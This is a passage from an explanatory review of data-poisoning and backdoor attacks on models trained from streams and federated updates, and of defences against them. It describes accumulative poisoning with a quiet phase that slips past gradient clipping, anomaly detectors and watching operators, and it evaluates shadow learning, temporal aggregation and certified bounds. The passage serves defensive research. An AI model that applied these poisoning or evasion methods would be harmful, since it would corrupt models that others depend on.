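ℓ(V; θ) − β ∇ℓ(V; θ)·∇ℓ(S; θ).

Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so their product is positive and the loss falls. During the quiet phase, the attacker moves θ to a place where the product is strongly negative. Learning from S then makes the model worse on V, even if S is clean. The attack must also keep the loss on V from rising much during the quiet phase, so an operator who watches accuracy sees little wrong.

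The largest effects come from a simulation of federated learning on CIFAR-10, in which the attacker altered the updates sent to the server rather than the images. The server used gradient clipping, a common precaution, to shorten any combined update longer than 10. Without a quiet phase, one poisoned update lowered accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%. With a quiet phase of 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 82.09%, and a single clean update then lowered it to 27.66%.

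The comparison depends heavily on the clipping. The table gives the accuracy after the final update for one setting of each attack.

| Longest update the server accepts | Poisoned update, no quiet phase | Clean update after a quiet phase |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10.2% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 83.1% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

Without a limit on update size, the attacker doesn't need a quiet phase, because one huge update reduces the model to guessing. A limit stops the huge update, but the attacker can get around it by using a quiet phase to spread the poisoning over many small updates. Very strict clipping blocked most of the damage in this setting, but it also slows ordinary training.

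The damage grew with the length of the quiet phase. A clean final batch did no harm after 50 steps, when accuracy was 84.1%, but accuracy fell to 63.0% after 200 steps and 41.7% after 500. If the final batch was also poisoned, accuracy fell to 68.7% after 50 steps and 15.6% after 500.

Altered images in ordinary online learning were far less destructive. A single poisoned batch lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points without a quiet phase, and by 3.3 to 12.0 points with one. Some of the largest drops also relied on raising the training algorithm's momentum, which controls how far earlier updates carry over into the next one. An attacker who controls only the data couldn't change that setting. Without raised momentum, and with no pixel changed by more than 16 steps out of 255, the largest drop was 8.9 points, from 80.0% to 71.1%.

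In most of the online runs, accuracy also fell by two or three points during the quiet phase, before the final batch. The attacker ended the phase if accuracy dropped below a set level, such as 80%. An alert operator might notice the decline, but could easily dismiss it in a stream whose accuracy varies naturally.

### Why the overall poison rate looks low

Even if every example in the quiet phase is poisoned, the phase lasts for only two of the 42 passes through the data, so the overall poison rate is 4.76%. With batches of 100 images, that means 20,000 clean batches followed by 1,000 fully poisoned ones, so a filter configured for the overall rate would use the wrong rate for every batch.

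In the federated simulation, the attacker could steer the result by altering only one update in 100, because the server clipped the sum of the updates rather than each one separately. This brings the overall rate down to about 0.05%. However, the attacker had to know what the honest devices would send. Pang and colleagues assume full access to the model and the random seeds, which few real attackers would have. If the server clipped each update before adding them up, an attacker would have to control more devices to achieve the same effect.

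In online learning, the attack did the most damage when a larger share of each batch was altered, but a smaller share still had some effect. When the attacker altered every image during the quiet phase and kept adapting the final batch, that batch lowered accuracy by 12.0 points. When the attacker altered a tenth of the images, accuracy fell by 6.2 points.

### What the detectors were looking for

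Pang and colleagues also tested whether four anomaly detectors could recognise the altered images. The first, kernel density, measures how close an example's representation lies to those of stored clean examples. The second estimates the local dimensionality of the data around an example, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its neighbours spread. The other two fit Gaussian distributions to the representations of clean data and flag examples that are unlikely under those distributions. One uses the same covariance matrix for every class, and the other uses a separate matrix for each.

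All four detectors rated images from the quiet phase as more normal than images from an ordinary poisoning attack. But these detectors compare each example individually with stored clean data, whereas spectral filters and activation clustering compare the suspicious examples with one another. The results therefore don't show how well accumulative poisoning would evade those two methods.

Those filters seem likely to struggle for three reasons. When every image in a window is altered, as in the single-task attacks of Pawlak and colleagues, the filter has no clean group for comparison. If only a tenth of the images were altered, a filter might have a better chance, provided the alterations shifted the representations in a common direction. But the attacker does not have to produce such a shift, because the attacker computes a separate alteration for each image and can change it as the model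 changes. And in the federated attack that lowered accuracy to 27.66%, the last update came from clean data, so even a perfect filter would have accepted it.

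## Defences that use the order and history of the data

A stream lacks much of what offline filters rely on, but it gives the defender information that a shuffled dataset doesn't contain. The defender can save earlier copies of the model and often knows when each example arrived and who supplied it. Several defences use this history to compensate when the sample is incomplete, the poison rate is unknown, or the poisoned and clean examples don't form separate groups.

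### Comparing the model with an earlier copy

In accumulative poisoning, the attacker tailors each batch to the current model. Zhu and colleagues use this against the attacker with a measure called Memorization Discrepancy. For an example x, the current model θₜ and a copy saved k passes earlier, it is

D(f(x; θₜ₋ₖ), f(x; θₜ)).

Here f gives the probabilities that a model assigns to the classes, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Clean images also score above zero, because the model has kept learning since the copy was saved. But poison computed for the current model affects the saved copy differently, so its score is usually higher. The defender can compute the score for one example at a time, without needing a full class or two separate groups of examples.

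The older copy of the network has to be old enough for the scores to separate poisoned images from clean ones. With a ResNet on CIFAR-10, clean images scored 0.43 on average and poisoned ones 0.73 when the copy was four passes old. When it was 28 passes old, the averages were 0.73 and 4.02. With VGG-11, the poisoned images scored lower than the clean ones at five of the six intervals up to 24 passes, and stood out only from 28 passes onwards.

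The defence built on this measure corrects suspicious examples instead of deleting them. If an example's score exceeds a threshold, the defender alters its pixels in small steps that reduce the model's loss, stopping when the score falls below the threshold or after a fixed number of steps. Adversarial training, an older defence, makes similar corrections to every example. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a model that started at 86.3%.

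| Defence | After 100 clean batches | After the quiet phase | After the damaging update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2% | 79.7% | 75.1% |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 80.1% | 75.3% |
| Correction by discrepancy | 84.7% | 81.2% | 77.3% |

The new method beat gradient clipping by only 2.2 percentage points, and by 1.6 and 0.5 points on two other datasets. Clipping did better on clean CIFAR-10 data and took about a thirteenth of the time per batch. Zhu and colleagues did not test a spectral or clustering filter, so the results don't show whether the method improves on those. The attacks were also short, because the attacker sent the damaging update as soon as the training loss passed a set limit. This took one batch without a defence and three with any of the defences. A quiet phase of 1,000 steps might leave a different trace.

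To test whether natural change would look like poison, Zhu and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 model photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. As they compared the model with older and older copies, the scores of the poisoned images rose more than those of the house numbers. This is encouraging, but house numbers are an abrupt change that a defender could notice in other ways. A new kind of bird that the model had learned since the copy was saved could also get a high score, because the two models would disagree about it.

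Scores rise even when the data don't change. Over 11 batches of clean CIFAR-10 images, the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.78. The defence therefore raises its threshold by a fixed amount with each batch. The defender estimates this amount from clean data collected before the untrusted stream begins. The defence assumes that the defender starts with clean data and that the model keeps changing at a predictable rate.

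Zhu and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the measure and limits how the poison affects the older model. Under the strictest limit, the damaging update lowered accuracy by 5.4 points instead of 30.0. They ran this test on an undefended model, so it measures how much damage an attacker gives up by hiding, but not how well the defence would work against that attacker.

### A second model that stops learning early

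An ordinary backdoor uses a fixed trigger, so its poison needn't depend on the current model. Shadow learning, which Wang, Hayase and colleagues designed to counter backdoor leakage, addresses this kind of poison. It still filters with SPECTRE but limits how long the poison that SPECTRE misses can build up.

The system keeps two models, a main model trained continuously on all the data and a second model trained only on filtered data. The main model learns the backdoor, so the system accepts its prediction unless it is the attacker's target label. In that case, the second model makes the final decision. In the experiments with handwritten digits, the main model might label a 7 with a black square as "1", and the second model could then label it "7".

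The second model trains briefly and then stops changing. In the simple model of the build-up without forgetting, poison that the filter misses adds m to the total each day, so stopping training after t days limits the total to mt. When the target class changes, the defender discards the second model and trains a new one from random weights, so the poison that reached the old one no longer matters.

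Stopping early works only if the network learns its ordinary task before the backdoor, which requires a low poison rate. Wang, Hayase and colleagues derive a sufficient condition for a simplified network with two layers and data in well-separated clusters. With L classes, an early-stopped network ignores the trigger with high probability if the poison rate is at most

1/(4(L − 1)).

For ten classes this is 2.8%, so the filter's job is to bring a higher rate below a limit of this kind.

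The table compares attack success rates after 1,200 rounds of federated learning. The SPECTRE column is for the version that uses average representations.

| Dishonest devices | CIFAR-10, SPECTRE alone | CIFAR-10, shadow learning | EMNIST digits, shadow learning | CIFAR-100, shadow learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 75.8% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 7.7% |
| 25% | 88.3% | 3.6% | 1.0% | 9.3% |
| 35% | 89.3% | 9.7% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
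| 45% | 90.9% | 18.7% | 5.0% | 22.5% |

With 3% of devices dishonest, the attack's success rate over 12,000 rounds stayed near 0.9% on CIFAR-10, 2.7% on CIFAR-100 and 3.0% on Tiny ImageNet. The other defences eventually failed in these long runs.

Shadow learning still requires an upper bound on the share of dishonest devices. The bound determines how many devices the filter rejects and helps determine when the second model stops training. In the experiments, the bound equalled the true share, which an operator would rarely know. The bound also has to hold in every round, so an attacker could exceed it by concentrating dishonest devices in a few rounds.

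Knowing the target label matters less. The defender can train a second model for each suspected label and keep those for which the filter separates the devices most clearly. With 30% dishonest devices, this always found the target when the defender could rule out at least one of the ten labels. It did somewhat worse when the defender couldn't rule out any.

Two other requirements may be harder to meet. The devices must report their representations and training accuracy truthfully, which Wang, Hayase and colleagues suggest enforcing with trusted hardware. The server also starts a new second model only when the main model's accuracy on the target label changes by more than two percentage points from one round to the next. A slow natural change might never cause such a jump, and the server would then keep using an outdated second model for that label.

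### Following each example through training

A defender can also use the history of individual examples. The defence in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* looked for examples whose loss fell unusually fast. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this rule can fail. The poisoned images from Narcissus, the clean-label attack that overlapped with clean images in earlier tests, had a higher loss than clean ones throughout training.

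Their method, Telltale, looks at the shape of the whole loss curve:

1. Train a network for many passes and record the loss on each example after each pass.
2. Discard the part of each curve from before the network's overall loss levelled off.
3. Compress the remaining curves with a small neural network to reduce noise.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes each curve as a combination of slow and fast oscillations.
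5. Cluster the results with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without needing to know how many there are.

Unlike 2-means clustering, DBSCAN can return a single group when the dataset is clean. Telltale also doesn't need trusted examples, a bound on the poison rate, or even classes. In one test, it found all the poison in a dataset for estimating people's ages from photographs.

On CIFAR-10, Telltale detected between 97.2% and 99.9% of the poisoned images in four attacks that used wrong labels, and flagged at most 0.23% of the clean images. It also detected 96% of the Narcissus images (24 of 25), which made up only 0.05% of the dataset, but flagged about 300 clean ones. On a completely clean dataset, it flagged 1.24% of the images, or about 620. Gao and colleagues found that Telltale did better than two newer detectors that had outperformed the spectral filter and activation clustering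 in earlier work.

However, Gao and colleagues designed Telltale to clean a finished dataset once, not to filter a stream. Their training runs took between 30 and 400 passes, and for Narcissus, the useful part of the curve began at pass 378. A defender could quarantine new data and run Telltale on each batch, but an update that normally takes one pass would then need dozens or hundreds.

A defender could also store recent examples and compute their loss under each new version of the deployed model. However, the loss would change as the model learned from newer data, which could hide the difference between clean and poisoned curves. The model would also have learned from the poison by the time the curves were long enough. These loss records might still help the defender decide which examples to leave out after rolling the model back, but Gao and colleagues did not test this.

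### Limiting when an attacker can act

None of these detectors is guaranteed to find the poison. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proves that some attacks cannot change a prediction, whether or not anyone detects them. The proof assumes a bound on the attack's timing instead of on the poison rate. An attack's earliness is how long before the end of data collection it began, and its duration is how long it lasted. The attacker may add or remove any number of examples during that time.

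Temporal aggregation divides the stream into periods, such as months. After each period, the defender trains a new classifier on only the last n periods. The latest k classifiers then vote on every input. This defence has a guarantee for attacks of limited earliness.

**Theorem (Wang and Feizi).** Let D₀, …, Dᵢ be the data from successive periods, and let the training procedure be deterministic. Let fⱼ be the classifier trained on periods j − n + 1 to j. For an input x, let y be the label with the most votes among the latest k classifiers, with ties going to the label with the lower number. Let N(y) be the number of votes for y among the classifiers fⱼ with i − k + 1 ≤ j ≤ i − τ. Suppose that for every other label y′,

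N(y) ≥ N(y′) + min(τ, k) + 1[y > y′],

where the last term is 1 if y has the higher number and 0 otherwise. Then the vote still gives y after any attack that adds or removes data only in the last τ periods.

The proof follows from counting votes. Poison from the last τ periods can affect only the last τ classifiers, and at worst they all vote for the same wrong label. Suppose 24 monthly classifiers vote on a headline and the attack began six months ago. Of the 18 older classifiers, 13 choose "politics" and five choose "world news". The attacker can raise "world news" to at most 11 votes, so "politics" still wins. The theorem holds for any input, including one that contains a trigger, but it guarantees only that the attack doesn't change the prediction, which may be wrong anyway.

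A second theorem covers attacks that could have happened at any time but lasted at most τ periods. Such an attack can affect up to τ + n − 1 classifiers, because each classifier trains on n periods. Training on fewer periods therefore gives more protection against short attacks.

Wang and Feizi tested the defence on 191,939 HuffPost headlines, published over 71 months in 41 categories. A classifier trained on the latest month alone got 54.1% of the headlines right. With 24 monthly classifiers voting, the guarantee covered a sizeable share of the test headlines for attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier or lasted up to 6–9 months, with little loss of accuracy.

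Even a unanimous vote couldn't extend the protection beyond 12 months, because an attacker active for longer would control more than half of the 24 classifiers. The guarantee is therefore better suited to stopping an attacker who adds a lot of poison in a short time. An attacker who adds a little every month can outlast it, and this kind of attack causes backdoor leakage.

Voting also works less well when the data change quickly. For world news, a classifier trained on the latest month was right 59.0% of the time, against 25.6% for one trained on the last 12 months. For travel headlines, the classifier trained on 12 months did better, at 62.3% against 52.3%. Votes from old classifiers are therefore probably least useful for subjects like world news.

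The main new assumption is that attackers can't choose the dates attached to their examples. This seems reasonable for a news site, where a contributor might submit a poisoned headline but couldn't backdate it. The guarantee also doesn't cover anything the classifiers share. In this experiment they all used representations from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, so a backdoor in RoBERTa could have affected every vote.

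### Bounding the damage from a permanent attacker

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider an attacker who can keep poisoning the data indefinitely. At each step, the attacker has a fixed probability ε of poisoning the next example. The attacker sees everything the model has done so far and can choose any poisoned example from an allowed set A, such as all inputs up to a certain length. They certify an upper limit on the attacker's average success over unlimited time.

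Let ℓ(θ) measure how well the attacker is doing when the model is θ, and let θ′ be the model after the next update. For any function λ of the model's parameters, the long-run average of ℓ is at most

c = max over θ and z in A of { E[λ(θ′)] + ℓ(θ) − λ(θ) },

where z is the poisoned example that the attacker has ready and E is the average over whether the next example is poisoned and which clean example arrives otherwise. (Strictly, c is the least upper bound, since a maximum may not exist.)

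One can think of λ as a record of the harm the attacker has stored up in the model for later. By the definition of c, at every step

ℓ(θ) ≤ c + λ(θ) − E[λ(θ′)].

Adding up these inequalities over many steps cancels every λ term except the first and last. If λ stays bounded, dividing by the number of steps leaves an average of at most c. The bound therefore also covers a quiet phase followed by a damaging update, because it includes any harm that the attacker prepares in advance.

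For example, suppose a learner estimates a number whose true value is 0, every clean example is 0, and 5% of the examples are poison of size at most 10. With learning rate η, the update is θ′ = (1 − η)θ + ηz. Let the error be ℓ(θ) = |θ|, and choose λ(θ) = |θ|/η. Then E[λ(θ′)] is at most (1 − η)|θ|/η + 0.05 × 10, and the formula for c reduces to 0.5. No attack strategy can keep the average error above 0.5, and an attacker who always sends 10 reaches this bound.

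It is hard to find a λ that gives a useful bound and can be computed. Bose and colleagues find one for mean estimation and for linear classifiers. They tested classifiers on pairs of image classes with 1% to 5% poison, and three kinds of attack always did less damage than the certificate allowed. They also used certificates to choose the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large parameters. For the digits 1 and 7, for instance, they tuned these settings on other pairs of digits. Settings with poor certificates were more vulnerable to the attacks.

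The attacker can aim for a high loss on any chosen set of inputs, which in principle allows a backdoor. But the image experiments measured only damage to ordinary accuracy, and Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. The certificate also assumes that the distribution of clean data and the probability of poison stay constant. An attacker who could supply a whole window at once would break the second assumption.

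### Frequent and infrequent attacks

Hu and Duan showed theoretically that steady poison in one direction can defeat any penalty on changing the model. They also study attacks that a learner can survive. They call an attack infrequent if it poisons a fixed number of tasks, K, as the total, T, grows, and frequent if it poisons a constant share of the tasks.

One proposed defence against infrequent attacks checks each pair of consecutive tasks. A large change in the model is ambiguous because the latest task may be poisoned or may be correcting damage from earlier poison. The check therefore compares the last two updates in a way that cancels the effect of everything before them. If the resulting score is far above its recent average, the defender discards both tasks and restores the model from before them. This method compares neighbouring tasks instead of comparing data within a complete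 dataset.

Hu and Duan prove that, with a suitable threshold in place of the recent average, the expected squared error of the final model is at most of order

K²/(δT),

where δ limits the probability that the check ever rejects a clean task. Ten times as many tasks therefore reduce the bound by a factor of ten, while twice as many poisoned tasks increase it fourfold. The size of each attack doesn't matter, because the check catches large ones and small ones do limited harm. The proof covers linear regression when the attacker changes only the labels, the same true relationship holds in every task, and enough tasks contain information about each parameter.

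In experiments with image classifiers, Hu and Duan poisoned 10 of 100 tasks, and the check detected all 10. On CIFAR-100, accuracy after discarding the detected tasks was close to that of an unattacked model. Accuracy stayed fairly stable during the attack, so it gave little warning on its own.

The check could flag natural change as poison. Its guarantee assumes that unpoisoned tasks agree on the right answer, but a sudden real change would also produce a high score. The exact method also needs a lot of storage. It stores about 3p² numbers for a model with p parameters, or three trillion for a model with a million parameters. An approximation reduces this to an amount proportional to p.

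This approach does not work when attacks are frequent, because the defender would discard most of the stream. If the poison is limited in size and averages to zero, Hu and Duan instead strengthen the penalty on changes in the directions where the attacker can do most damage. In a special case, they prove that the error from the attack then shrinks in proportion to 1/T, with a better constant than that of an earlier method.

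iCaRL, a method that mixes stored examples into each new task, resisted infrequent attacks better than elastic weight consolidation, which only penalises changes to the model. But iCaRL did significantly worse under frequent attacks. Neither guarantee covers an ordinary backdoor attack, which is both frequent and consistent.

### Using records of who supplied the data

The dates used in temporal aggregation are one kind of provenance record, a record of where data came from. If a defender also recorded who supplied each example, they could limit each source's influence and remove all of a source's data once some of it turned out to be poisoned. They could also use the dates to find a saved copy of the model from before the attack.

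Some limits per source are already common in federated learning, and the leakage experiments of Wang, Hayase and colleagues included two. One limited the length of each update and added random noise. The other, FoolsGold, gave less weight to devices whose updates resembled one another, since one attacker might control them all. Neither prevented the backdoor, and nor did the other defences in those experiments.

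Both defences limit only what a device can do in one round. A limit on each source's total contribution might work better, since the number of poisoned examples often matters more than their share of the data. If an attacker needed 250 documents to plant a backdoor and each source could contribute only five, the attack would need 50 sources. None of these experiments tested such a limit. Wang and Feizi point out that one attacker can pose as many users, so the protection would depend on how hard it is to create new accounts.

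A defender could also judge each source by all of its data. Wang, Hayase and colleagues tested a version of shadow learning in which each device reported the average representation of all its images, instead of only those with the target label. When every device held a similar mixture of digits, the attack succeeded 2.2% of the time with 15% dishonest devices. When each device held only four of the ten digits, the success rate rose to 67.6%, because the differences between honest devices hid the dishonest ones.
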